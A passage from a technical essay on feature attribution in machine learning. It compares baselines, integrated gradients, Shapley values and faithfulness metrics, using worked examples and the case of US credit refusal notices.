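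On the running example, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, putting all of $P$ on the input gives the same scores as gradient times input, and spreading it evenly along the line between them gives those of IG. Spreading it evenly over the unit square gives $(\tfrac13,\tfrac12)$. The linear loan model has influences of $(2,3)$ for every $P$. But if income counts only up to a cap of 5, with a coefficient of 1, its influence is 1 among applicants below the cap and 0 among those above it. Over all applicants, its influence equals the share below the cap. A lender could therefore claim that income has no influence on its decisions by reporting only the figure for high earners.

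It is often clearer from the application which $P$ to use than which baseline to use. An applicant who asks what a small change to their file would do needs $P$ concentrated on that file. An auditor who asks how the model treats applicants from one district needs $P$ to be the distribution of applicants from that district. The auditor still has to decide how finely to divide the population, because a feature that helps one group and harms another can have an average influence of zero across the two.

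Leino and colleagues tested whether averaging influence over a class identifies the units that matter for recognising it. In an image network, they computed the average influence of each unit in one layer over all images of a class, kept the units with the largest positive and negative influence, and switched off the rest. For five randomly chosen classes, the reduced network recognised more of the class than the original did. For chainsaws, the share it recognised rose from 14% to 71%, without false alarms. Choosing units by their average activity raised it only to 21%. They picked the number of units that gave the best result for each class, which inflates these figures, but the gap between the two ways of choosing units is large.

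They also claim that their second axiom makes the scores depend only on the model's behaviour on real data, which isn't quite right because a partial derivative compares an input with neighbours that may be impossible. For example, when $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, the models $x_1$ and $1001x_1-1000x_2$ agree on all the data, but their influences are $(1,0)$ and $(1001,-1000)$.

Influence scores do not satisfy completeness, and Leino and colleagues see no reason to require it. They cite an analysis of two measures of voting power, only one of them complete, which found that the better choice depends on how independent the voters are. In that case, whether to require completeness depends on the application. The later paper *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) lets the user define $P$ but uses the straight line from IG throughout because of its provable properties.

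### Reporting the choice

A question rarely determines the measure completely, so whoever computes the scores has some room to choose the explanation they like. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items that anyone reporting attributions should disclose, and illustrate it with a credit risk model.

| What to report | Credit-risk illustration |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output explained | Boosted decision trees; probability of default |
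| 2. What counts as a feature, and how the scores are displayed | 14 columns of a credit file |
| 3. Baseline or reference distribution | 1,000 samples from the training data |
| 4. How absent features get their values | Marginal version |
| 5. Path, or sampling of feature subsets | Exact algorithm for trees |
| 6. Axioms satisfied and not satisfied | Completeness, symmetry, dummy, linearity and others satisfied |
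| 7. Approximation error and randomness | No sampling error |
| 8. Whether randomising the model changes the scores | Similarity to the original scores below 0.1 |
| 9. A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| 10. Known failure modes that apply | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

With these entries, another researcher could reproduce the scores and notice if a lender had changed its references from one year to the next. But it is easy to fill in such a list without much thought. The illustration gives no sampling error, although the 1,000 references are a sample, and it omits the stability measure that item 9 requires.

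A more serious weakness is that the checklist requires a statement of the baseline but no explanation of why it suits the question. The illustration compares a borrower with the whole training set, which would include people the model rates as bad risks. A refused applicant who wants to know how they differ from the people who got loans would receive a fully documented answer to a different question. Disclosure also does not stop a lender from computing the scores under several baselines and disclosing the most convenient one.

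A lender could deal with both problems by fixing its reference population in advance, such as everyone it approved in the previous year, and by reporting when another defensible population would change the main reason. The applicant at $(2,4)$ would then learn that income separates them from one group of successful applicants and repayment history separates them from another. This is more useful than either reason alone, especially if they can improve only their repayment history.

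## What it means for an attribution to be faithful

A lender can choose its reference population to suit the applicant's question, report that choice in full, and still give scores that misdescribe its model. To check for this, we need a definition of faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The attribution for the eye-disease network was plausible because the high scores fell on lesions, where a doctor would also look, but the network may have relied on something else.

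A plausible explanation can even improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make fewer mistakes, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. An unfaithful explanation could do harm in a courtroom, where a judge who sees a convincing one alongside a prediction of reoffending may believe that the model relied on legitimate grounds.

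Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This is right for most trained networks, but researchers can build models whose workings they know in advance. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol that trains a text classifier to rely on a planted keyword, then checks whether the attribution method gives that keyword a high score.

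It's hard to say what a model's reasoning process is, so researchers test for faithfulness by making assumptions about it. A common assumption is that two models reason in the same way if and only if they make the same predictions. A method that explains two models differently when their predictions are the same is then unfaithful, so implementation invariance becomes a test of faithfulness as well as an axiom. But passing this test proves little, since a rule that gives every feature of every model a score of 1 also passes. The tests below set aside the reasoning process and measure only how the model's output changes when the input changes.

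### Infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat the scores as predictions. If someone shifts the input by a vector $I$, the scores should predict the change in output. Infidelity is the expected squared error of that prediction:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I\sim\mu_I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top\phi - [f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

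Here $\mu_I$ is the distribution of shifts that the user considers meaningful, and $\phi_i$ is a score per unit of change in feature $i$. To test IG or the Shapley value, one divides each score by $x_i - x'_i$. In the running example, $x_1x_2^2$ with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, the divisor is 1. Suppose the user sets one of the two features to zero, each with probability ½. The output falls from 1 to 0 either way, so infidelity is

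$$\tfrac12(\phi_1-1)^2 + \tfrac12(\phi_2-1)^2$$

This is $\tfrac{5}{18}$ for IG's scores and $\tfrac14$ for the Shapley value's. Only $(1,1)$ brings it to zero, and those scores violate completeness.

Two other common measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. They apply to a rationale $R$, which is a set of features that someone presents as the basis of the prediction. If $s$ is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class, then

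$$\mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(R \text{ alone})$$

High comprehensiveness supports the claim that the model needed these features. Low sufficiency, despite the name, supports the claim that they were enough.

A rationale can do well on comprehensiveness and badly on sufficiency, or the reverse. Suppose the rationale is $R=\{x_1\}$ at the input $(1,1)$, and we replace missing features with zero and treat the output as $s$. The output of $x_1x_2^2$ is zero if either feature is missing, so comprehensiveness is 1, the best value, and sufficiency is also 1, the worst. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$, either feature alone keeps the output at 1, so both measures are 0, which is the worst value for comprehensiveness and the best for sufficiency.

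Testing an attribution this way requires turning it into a rationale by keeping the $k$ highest-scoring words. *ERASER* sets $k$ to the average number of words that people marked in the same dataset, so the test still depends partly on human judgement. It also reports averages across rationales made from the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

The benchmark's results show how far plausibility and these measures can diverge. On articles about medical trials, attention weights, which a network uses to combine its input words, scored 0.506 out of 1 for agreement with the passages that people had marked. Random scores got 0.014. Yet deleting the words with the highest attention weights raised the model's confidence by 0.002 on average. Gradient scores hardly agreed with people, at 0.016, but deleting their top words lowered the confidence by 0.046. Even if the model used the words with high attention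 weights, deleting them might have little effect, because a long article may repeat the same evidence elsewhere.

### Signs and slopes

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, call an attribution method locally qualitatively faithful if the signs of its scores are right in some neighbourhood of every input. If a feature has a positive score, raising it alone must raise the output and lowering it alone must lower the output. The reverse holds for a negative score. The method is globally qualitatively faithful if the signs are right over the feature's whole range. A strong version also requires that a feature with a score of zero have no effect.

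Global faithfulness is often impossible. Potyka and colleagues consider a detector that flags values far from zero, with an output of 0.56 at $-0.5$, 0.5 at 0 and 0.73 at 1. The output falls and then rises as the value increases from $-0.5$ to 1, so neither a positive nor a negative score is right throughout. They conclude that no method can be globally qualitatively faithful to this model. However, their definition restricts only positive and negative scores, so it allows a score of zero, and the conclusion holds only under the strong version of the definition.

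For differentiable models, the gradient is always locally qualitatively faithful, since the output rises near any point where the derivative is positive. Every other method with this property must agree with the gradient in quality. If the score is positive, then for small enough $h$ the ratio

$$\frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x)}{h}$$

is positive, where $e_i$ is the unit vector for feature $i$. Its limit, the partial derivative, cannot then be negative. Potyka and colleagues call such methods qualitatively equivalent to the gradient, which slightly overstates the result. The theorem forbids opposite signs, but it still allows a method that gives every feature zero.

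Quantitative faithfulness requires the scores to predict the size of small changes:

$$f(x+h) = f(x) + h^\top\phi + e(h), \qquad \frac{e(h)}{\lVert h\rVert}\to 0 \text{ as } h\to 0$$

This is the textbook definition of the gradient, so for a differentiable model the gradient is the only quantitatively faithful attribution. The theorem is correct, but it follows directly from how faithfulness is defined.

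On the flat-topped function, the gradient was zero where completeness required a score of 1. The gradient and the score required by completeness can also have opposite signs. For $f = x(2-x)$, with baseline 0 and input 1.5, the output rises from 0 to 0.75, so every complete method must give the feature 0.75. But the derivative at 1.5 is $-1$, so raising the feature further lowers the output, and a qualitatively faithful method cannot give it a positive score.

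The difference between a slope and a change from the baseline also affects an experiment in which Potyka and colleagues compared attributions with the weights of logistic regressions, which they took as the truth. Over three datasets, the average rank correlation with the weights was 1 for the gradient, at least 0.976 for LIME, and between $-0.07$ and 0.27 for the Shapley scores computed by the SHAP software. They take this as a sign that Shapley scores can be highly misleading on continuous data. But the experiment shows that Shapley scores are not slopes, which was already clear from the formula. Even exact Shapley scores would do badly on this test, because marginal scores for the log odds depend on a feature's distance from its average as well as its weight. A heavily weighted feature with a value near its average should therefore get a low score.

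### A common form for the tests

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write eight tests in a single form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e;x,s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega;s)\bigr]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $x$ the input and $s$ the model's output. Each comparison $\omega$ fixes an altered input $x'$. The comparison distribution $\nu$ determines how much each altered input counts. The assessment rule $\ell$ rates the model's response to one altered input, with higher ratings more favourable to the explanation. The aggregation rule $\mathcal{A}$ combines the ratings into one number.

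To rebuild infidelity, draw $I$ from $\mu_I$, set $x' = x - I$, rate each comparison by

$$\ell = -\bigl(s(x)-s(x')-\phi^\top(x-x')\bigr)^2$$

and take the mean. The result is infidelity with a minus sign, so it ranks any two attributions in the same order as the original.

| Test | Altered inputs | Rating of the response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Input shifted by a random vector | Higher for a smaller squared error in the predicted change | Mean |
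| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features at the baseline | Actual drop, paired with the sum of the scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | Higher for a larger drop | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | Higher for a smaller drop | One comparison |
| Prediction gap, important features | Noise added to the top-scoring features | Higher for a larger change in either direction | Mean |
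| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Noise added to the other features | Higher for a smaller change in either direction | Mean |

Infidelity tests every attribution on the same altered inputs and uses the attribution's scores to compute the rating. Comprehensiveness uses the rationale to determine the altered input, so it tests different rationales on different inputs. The aggregation also matters, because multiplying every score by 10 leaves the correlation unchanged but can greatly increase the infidelity.

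Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse another's ranking of attributions. Their model has four features, each on or off, and outputs 20 when all are on. Switching off only the first, second, third or fourth feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. Infidelity here weights these four comparisons equally, and the other two measures use the top two features of each attribution.

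| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(12,3,2,1)$ | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| $(2,4,3,1)$ | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| $(2,1,4,3)$ | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different row scores best on each measure. The scores in the top row match the four single drops exactly, so their infidelity is zero. But features 3 and 4 are largely redundant with each other. Removing either one alone causes a drop of at most 2, while removing both causes a drop of 19, compared with 14 for removing features 1 and 2. The bottom row therefore scores best on comprehensiveness.

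The squared error in infidelity does not cause this reversal. If infidelity used only the comparison in which features 3 and 4 are both off, the top row would predict a drop of 3 and the bottom row a drop of 7. The actual drop is 19, so the bottom row would score better on infidelity as well.

### The measure inside the test

A comparison distribution is a measure on the input space, so anyone who hopes to settle the choice of measure by testing for faithfulness has to choose another measure first. Infidelity ranks three familiar attributions of $x_1x_2^2$ differently depending on where the test looks:

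| Comparisons, from the input $(1,1)$ | IG $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$ | Shapley value $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | Gradient times input $(1,2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| One feature at a time set to 0 | 0.278 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One feature at a time lowered by 0.1 | 0.0098 | 0.011 | 0.00005 |

IG and the Shapley value tie for best in the top row, the Shapley value is best in the middle row, and the gradient is best by a wide margin in the bottom row. The attribution that minimises infidelity also depends on the comparisons used.

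The top row tests only completeness. Yeh and colleagues show that when the baseline is the only comparison, an attribution has the lowest possible infidelity exactly when it is complete. Sarpong and Commey list the same check as "functional faithfulness" and note that complete methods pass it trivially. The scores $(2,-1)$, from the path that first goes around the unit square, also get a perfect 0, and so does a rule that always gives the whole change to feature 1. For IG, this result confirms only that the software computed the integral accurately.

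Attributions can have zero infidelity on every possible comparison and still not answer the applicant's question. The refused applicant got three sets of scores from the lender's linear model, one for each baseline. In each set, dividing every score by its feature's distance from the baseline gives the model's coefficients, $(2,3)$, which predict every change in output exactly. All three sets are therefore faithful by this test, although they disagree about the main reason for the refusal.

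### What US credit disclosure settles

Since 1976, amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act have required US lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act, these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders may not leave out a principal reason, but they needn't explain how a factor counted against the applicant or use any particular method to choose the reasons. Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination, since a lender who has to explain a refusal is less free to base it on a forbidden ground. The notices are also meant to help applicants improve their records and correct errors.

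Shanklin and colleagues use this setting to examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022. It groups related features into factors and computes Shapley scores for the log odds of default, using one approved profile as the baseline. The notice then lists the $k$ factors with the largest scores. Shanklin and colleagues show that this ranks possible notices exactly as a test in their common form would. The test replaces a random group $D$ of the applicant's $m$ factors with the values of the approved profile. It then correlates the drop in log odds with the share of the notice's factors that are in $D$. Each group has a weight proportional to

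$$\frac{1}{\binom{m}{|D|}\,|D|\,(m-|D|)}$$

With four factors, each single factor and each group of three gets twice the weight of each pair. These are the Shapley value's weights, so the notices that the procedure selects always do best on the test. A lender therefore could not offer a good result as independent evidence, but writing the procedure as a test shows which choices need a defence.

An approved profile close to the passing score suits this setting. The notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and an applicant who wants to qualify needs to know where they fell short. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The procedure allows such a profile, although the Wells Fargo researchers illustrated the procedure with a profile at the favourable 75th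 percentile of every feature.

This still leaves more than one choice of reference. The other example method uses the average of all applicants, so the rules permit a reference near the passing score but don't require one. Comparisons with different profiles near the passing score can also give different main reasons, just as comparisons with the two groups of approved applicants did. If the passing score in that example is 26, applicants at $(2.5,7)$ and $(7,4)$ both just pass, but a comparison with the first points to repayment history and a comparison with the second points only to income.

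How to treat interactions is even less settled. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log odds of default by 4, but neither does so alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally between its two factors, giving 2 to each.

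| Two reasons on the notice | Sum of Shapley scores | Drop in log odds if the applicant fixes both |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Late payments, heavy credit use | 5 | 7 |
| Short history, heavy credit use | 4 | 4 |

The procedure selects the top row, while comprehensiveness on the log-odds scale selects the middle one. Fixing the heavy credit use alone would lower the log odds by 4, more than fixing any factor on the notice the procedure produces. If the credit bureau had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

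Ranking factors by the effect of fixing each one alone does not solve the problem either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing one changes nothing, so neither would appear as a reason. Regulation B doesn't specify how to divide such effects between factors. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking has to argue for it, and they leave the assessment and aggregation rules for future work.

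### One requirement or several

Shanklin and colleagues think the tests disagree because faithfulness is a single relation between an explanation and a model that the general definition specifies incompletely. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of scores alone does not make one. The scores might be meant to forecast how the output will change, to rank the features, or to pick out the features that matter, and the claim depends on how the explanation is used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, had already called the requirement "vague and incomplete". They want explanations to be faithful to the chain of causes that people will read into them. Many applicants who see "income" on a refusal notice would probably infer that a higher income would have helped, so on this view that inference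 should at least be correct.

One rival view is that the tests measure different things under the same name. Shanklin and colleagues reply that all eight share a standard of accuracy, because each judges an explanation by the model's outputs at the input and at the altered inputs. But they admit only tests that do this, which weakens their reply. Their form excludes tests that retrain the model without certain features. It also can't test whether an attribution describes the internal route to the output, which some people care about and the phrase "reasoning process" suggests. Two networks with the same outputs would get the same verdict on any given attribution, even if it described the workings of only one of them. For people who care about the internal route, faithfulness to behaviour and faithfulness to mechanism are different requirements, and a test of the first can't establish the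 second, whichever comparisons it uses.

The other rival view is that the tests all measure the same thing, but badly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) applied reliability checks to measures of faithfulness for image explanations and found them unreliable for the model it studied. According to the paper, the cause is hard to trace because the model, the attribution method and the measure are tightly coupled. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) compares such measures with the known fidelity of explanations for a purpose-built model. According to Shanklin and colleagues, it concludes that some of the measures are too unreliable for real use.

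Measurement error is surely part of the problem, since deleting features can create inputs unlike anything the model was trained on. But it can't explain why the three measures give three different winners in the four-feature example, where every output is known exactly. We also have to specify what an attribution claims even when we know how the model works. In a logistic regression, for example, we know every weight but still have to decide whether a faithful score is the weight itself or the weight times the feature's distance from its average.

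The best explanation for why output-based tests disagree is that the faithfulness requirement does not fully specify which comparisons to make. A claim that an attribution is faithful means little unless it includes the comparisons used and a reason for choosing them. The reason matters because an incomplete requirement lets a lender choose a test that suits it after seeing the scores.

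## Choosing the measure by optimising a score

A user who can't decide between measures might choose the attribution that scores best on a test of faithfulness. This sounds more objective than arguing about baselines. It is also easy when the test is infidelity, because a formula gives the best attribution directly.

### The attribution with the least infidelity

Write $\Delta(I) = f(x) - f(x-I)$ for the drop in output when the input shifts by $I$. Minimising infidelity, the expected squared gap between this drop and the predicted drop $I^\top\phi$, is ordinary least squares, with the shifts as the data and the scores as the coefficients. Setting the derivative to zero gives

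$$\mathbb{E}[II^\top]\,\phi = \mathbb{E}[I\,\Delta(I)], \qquad \phi^* = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[II^\top]\bigr)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[I\,\Delta(I)]$$

The inverse exists as long as the shifts together span the input space. Yeh and colleagues prove the same result in a form that replaces $\Delta(I)$ with $I$ times the average gradient between $x-I$ and $x$. The two are equal because IG is complete. Any other complete method could replace IG in the formula, so the result does not favour IG. Once the model and the input are given, the only remaining choice is the distribution of shifts.

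In the running example, $f = x_1x_2^2$ with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, suppose the shifts set $x_1$, $x_2$ or both to zero, with probability $\tfrac13$ each. The output drops from 1 to 0 in all three cases, and the equations become

$$2\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 2, \qquad \phi_1 + 2\phi_2 = 2$$

The solution is $(\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$. These scores predict a drop of $\tfrac23$ when one feature is removed and $\tfrac43$ when both are. Each prediction is off by $\tfrac13$, so the infidelity is $\tfrac19$. The infidelity is higher for the Shapley value ($\tfrac16$) and IG ($\tfrac5{27}$), because both predict the joint removal exactly but are less accurate on the single removals. The optimal scores sum to $\tfrac43$ although the output changed by only 1, so minimising infidelity here violates completeness.

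Other comparisons lead to other solutions:

| Comparisons, from the input $(1,1)$ | Scores with the least infidelity | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Set $x_1$ or $x_2$ to 0, equally often, never both | $(1,1)$ | $2$ |
| Set $x_1$, $x_2$ or both to 0, equally often | $(\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$ | $\tfrac43$ |
| Nearly always set both to 0, otherwise $x_1$ or $x_2$ equally often | close to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | close to $1$ |
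| Nearly always set both to 0, otherwise $x_2$ twice as often as $x_1$ | close to $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$ | close to $1$ |
| Lower $x_1$ or $x_2$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ | $(1,\,2-\varepsilon)$ | $3-\varepsilon$ |
| Replace both with random noise around 0, standard deviation $\tfrac12$ | $(0.58,\,0.33)$ | $0.92$ |

The table contains nearly every attribution this example has produced so far. Vanishingly small shifts give the gradient, $(1,2)$. Yeh and colleagues prove this for differentiable models in general. They also recover the Shapley value by weighting the removed sets in a particular way, with infinite weight on removing everything, which amounts to imposing completeness. If the remaining comparisons remove $x_2$ alone twice as often as $x_1$ alone, the best scores are IG's. More generally, if a share $p$ of the single removals are of $x_1$, the solution approaches $(p,\,1-p)$.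 Mixtures of the two paths along the edges produced the same splits, with the same free number $p$.

Yeh and colleagues suggest noisy baselines because a fixed baseline doesn't account for noise in the data. The amount of noise is then another choice. The example gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ with hardly any noise and $(1,0)$ with a standard deviation of 1.

### Attributions as linear fits

Infidelity belongs to a larger family of fitting problems. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, IG and KernelSHAP (an algorithm for Shapley values), all approximate the model near the input with a simpler function. The methods differ only in which altered inputs count (the neighbourhood) and how they penalise errors (the loss).

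IG fits this description if the neighbourhood is spread evenly along the line from baseline to input and the loss is the squared distance to the model's gradient. The single vector that minimises the average loss is then the average gradient, and multiplying it by the change in each feature gives IG. If the neighbourhood shrinks to the input itself, the best vector is the gradient there. The choice of loss also matters. In the running example, keeping IG's neighbourhood but penalising errors in the predicted output fixes only the sum of the scores, at 1.35. It doesn't determine how that sum is divided between the two features, because they move together along the line.

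Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method can be optimal in every neighbourhood. In the running example, for instance, the gradient's scores do best on small shifts and worst when both features go to zero. Linear models are an exception because the same coefficients fit everywhere. A linear fit to any other model must be wrong somewhere, so the user has to decide where errors matter least.

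They advise choosing among methods by faithfulness to the model. One way to apply this advice is to require that a method recover the coefficients of a linear model. This would rule out the path weight $g=\alpha$, which halves them. But the gradient passes, as do IG and the Shapley value when each score is divided by the change in its feature. To choose among these three, the user still needs to know which altered inputs matter, which was the original question.

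### Optimising recall for linear models

Taimeskhanov and Garreau optimise over the measures. For this result, each feature's measure is a probability measure that stays the same for all inputs, and the model is linear, $f(x) = w\cdot x$, on the unit box. Features whose weight exceeds a threshold $\beta$ in absolute value count as the ones the model uses. Recall is the share of these features that get a score of at least $\alpha$ in absolute value.

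Because the model is linear, only the centre of mass $m_j$ of each measure matters:

$$a_j = \int w\cdot y\,d\mu_j(y) = w\cdot m_j$$

Recall is therefore perfect exactly when $|w\cdot m_j| \ge \alpha$ for every feature that the model uses. This reduces a search over all measures to a search for a few points in a box, each of which must lie outside the strip between two parallel hyperplanes. Taimeskhanov and Garreau recommend the theorem as a sanity check, since a measure's centre of mass can be computed to see where it falls.

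The theorem places no condition on the measures of features that the model doesn't use, so recall alone is a poor target. Suppose $w = (2,3,0)$ and $\alpha = 1$, and all three measures put their whole weight on the point $(1,1,1)$. Every feature then scores 5, so recall is perfect even though the model doesn't use the third feature. Precision, the share of high-scoring features that the model uses, would detect this mistake.

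A much better choice is to put all the weight of $\mu_j$ on the point with 1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. The score is then $w_j$, and recall is perfect for every linear model as long as $\alpha \le \beta$. But we know this choice is better only because we already accept the coefficients as the right answer.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau acknowledge this dependence on ground truth as one of two limits. The other is that many measures share a centre of mass, so the best point does not determine a unique measure. With one feature, putting all the weight on $\tfrac12$ and spreading it evenly from 0 to 1 give the same score for every linear model. For $x^2$ the scores are $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac13$, and recall on linear models cannot show which is better.

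They also warn that the best measures generally depend on $w$. For example, a measure centred on $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ gives a score of 2.5 when $w = (2,3)$ but 0 when $w = (2,-2)$. They suggest looking for measures that are optimal for every model in a class, if any exist.

### Tuned baselines, weights and paths

Nobody has this kind of ground truth for an ordinary image classifier, so methods tuned on one must use a proxy. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* tunes the weights on baselines separately for each image. By default it uses six baselines: a black image, a white image, the image's median colour, the average colour of its corners, and two images of random noise. For each baseline, it computes IG and counts how many of the top-scoring pixels it has to mask before the output falls to a set fraction of its original value. The baseline's weight is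 inversely proportional to that count, so a baseline that needs 1,000 masked pixels gets four times the weight of one that needs 4,000.

The paper compares this with the equal weights of expected gradients on seven pretrained image classifiers. Its main metric is Deletion, the area under the curve of the model's output as the top-scoring pixels are removed, where lower is better. Deletion fell by 19% to 36%, with the largest drop on ResNet101, from 0.057 to 0.037. A second metric, Overlap, improved by 6% to 19%.

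The Deletion result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method chose its weights using a closely related masking test and so was likely to do well. The procedure for weighting baselines also has to start by choosing a colour to replace the masked pixels. The paper acknowledges that the pixel count is only a proxy for fidelity. Its theoretical argument assumes that baselines with lower counts put more attribution on the truly relevant pixels, and the paper checks this assumption against outlines of the objects in the images. This check would penalise a baseline that correctly showed a model's reliance on the background.

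*Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification* set its weight $e^\alpha$ by hand rather than optimising it. The network had 99.80% validation accuracy on OASIS-1 brain scans. The researchers clipped the scores at the 60th and 95th percentiles and judged by eye that the highlighted regions matched clinical signs of dementia. They report no measure of faithfulness and show no maps from ordinary IG, so we can't tell whether the weight helped.

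The path can be tuned too. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, look for the path along which the output moves up and down as little as possible in total:

$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \Bigl|\frac{d}{dt}f(\gamma(t))\Bigr|\,dt$$

They call the shortest path by this measure of length a geodesic, and support it with an axiom named no-cancellation completeness:

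$$\sum_i |a_i| = |f(x) - f(x')|$$

The axiom is meant to prevent large positive and negative scores that cancel in the sum. Salek and Enguehard claim to prove that a path satisfies the axiom if and only if it is a geodesic.

The theorem is false. A counterexample is $f = x_1 - x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(2,1)$. The model is linear, so every path gives the scores $(2,-1)$. Their absolute values sum to 3 while the output changes by 1, so every path violates the axiom. One of those paths is the straight line, which is a geodesic because the output rises steadily along it. The proof wrongly assumes that a geodesic always runs parallel to the gradient.

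The converse also fails. In the running example, a path can raise $x_2$ to 1, raise $x_1$ to 2, and then lower $x_1$ back to 1. Its scores, $(1,0)$, satisfy the axiom even though the output overshoots its final value and then returns to it.

The axiom itself is also hard to accept, because it forbids scores that are plainly right, such as $(2,-1)$ when $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is debt. Geodesics do not determine which path to use either, because any path on which the output never reverses has the minimum length. In the running example, these paths include the straight line and both paths along the edges, which give scores of $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ respectively.

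The method still did well in practice. On 100 photographs from the Pascal VOC 2012 dataset, with a black baseline, it scored 0.27 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.21 for IG and 0.16 for random scores, so its margin over random was about twice IG's. It also led on a log-odds metric, with 1.44 against 1.25 for IG. Salek and Enguehard give no confidence intervals for these results. They had not tuned the method on these metrics, which makes the result more convincing than the Deletion figures above, but they suggest doing so in future. Each image took about 14 minutes, roughly 840 times as long as IG. Their software minimises a rough substitute for the path length, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem.

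Their other experiment came closer to circular reasoning. It used a toy dataset in which two classes of points form interlocking half-moons. The researchers ranked the points by the sum of their absolute attribution scores and measured what share of the top half the model assigned to the upper moon. Summarised over a range of noise levels, the geodesic method got 0.531, IG 0.487 and random scores 0.299. But any method that satisfies the no-cancellation axiom ranks the points by the change in output, which is nearly the same as ranking them by the model's own prediction. Even a rule that always gives the whole change to feature 1 would therefore come close to the maximum of 0.6.

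Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, tune the path and the baseline together to find which small changes would make the model treat the input like a chosen example from another class, rather than to improve a metric. Starting at the input, they take steps that bring the network's internal representation closer to that of the example. These steps form the path, and the point where they end is the baseline. The optimisation has a clear purpose, but the attribution scores depend on which example the user picks. They also depend on a hidden layer, so two networks with the same outputs can get different scores, which violates implementation invariance.

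*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* divides each small change in output among the features, giving a feature with partial derivative $g_i$ a share proportional to $\exp(g_i^2/\tau)$. A higher temperature $\tau$ makes the shares more equal. The theory does not determine the best temperature, so the researchers tried values from 0.001 to 1,000 and chose about 3 using the same kinds of metrics that they used to report their results.

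On ImageNet photographs with six networks, the method beat its strongest rival by an average of only 0.44% on three fidelity metrics based on pixel rankings. But its agreement with object outlines was about 28% better than the next-best method's, and its scores were about 55 times more stable under small changes to the input. On photographs of pets with five other networks, it fell 0.40% short of the strongest rival on fidelity but kept most of its advantage in outline agreement and stability.

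It is easy to make attributions stable by violating the dummy axiom. Since $\exp(0) = 1$, a feature with a derivative of zero still gets a share of the credit. If the model is $f = x_1$, with baseline $(0,0)$, input $(1,1)$ and $\tau = 3$, a second feature that the model ignores gets 42% of the credit. For $f = x_1 - x_2$ at $(2,1)$, the scores are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. These satisfy the no-cancellation axiom only by giving a positive score to $x_2$, which lowers the output.

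As $\tau$ grows, each of the $n$ features gets $1/n$ of the change in output, whatever the model does. Yeh and colleagues had already pointed out that a constant explanation is the least sensitive to the input. The 2026 paper itself warns that stability and low noise do not guarantee faithfulness.

### When a metric can settle the choice

An obvious objection to all of these procedures is that they are circular, since somebody had to choose the comparisons inside the metric. For infidelity we can write down exactly where that choice ends up. With three equally likely removals in the running example, the best scores are weighted sums of the model's outputs at the corners of the square:

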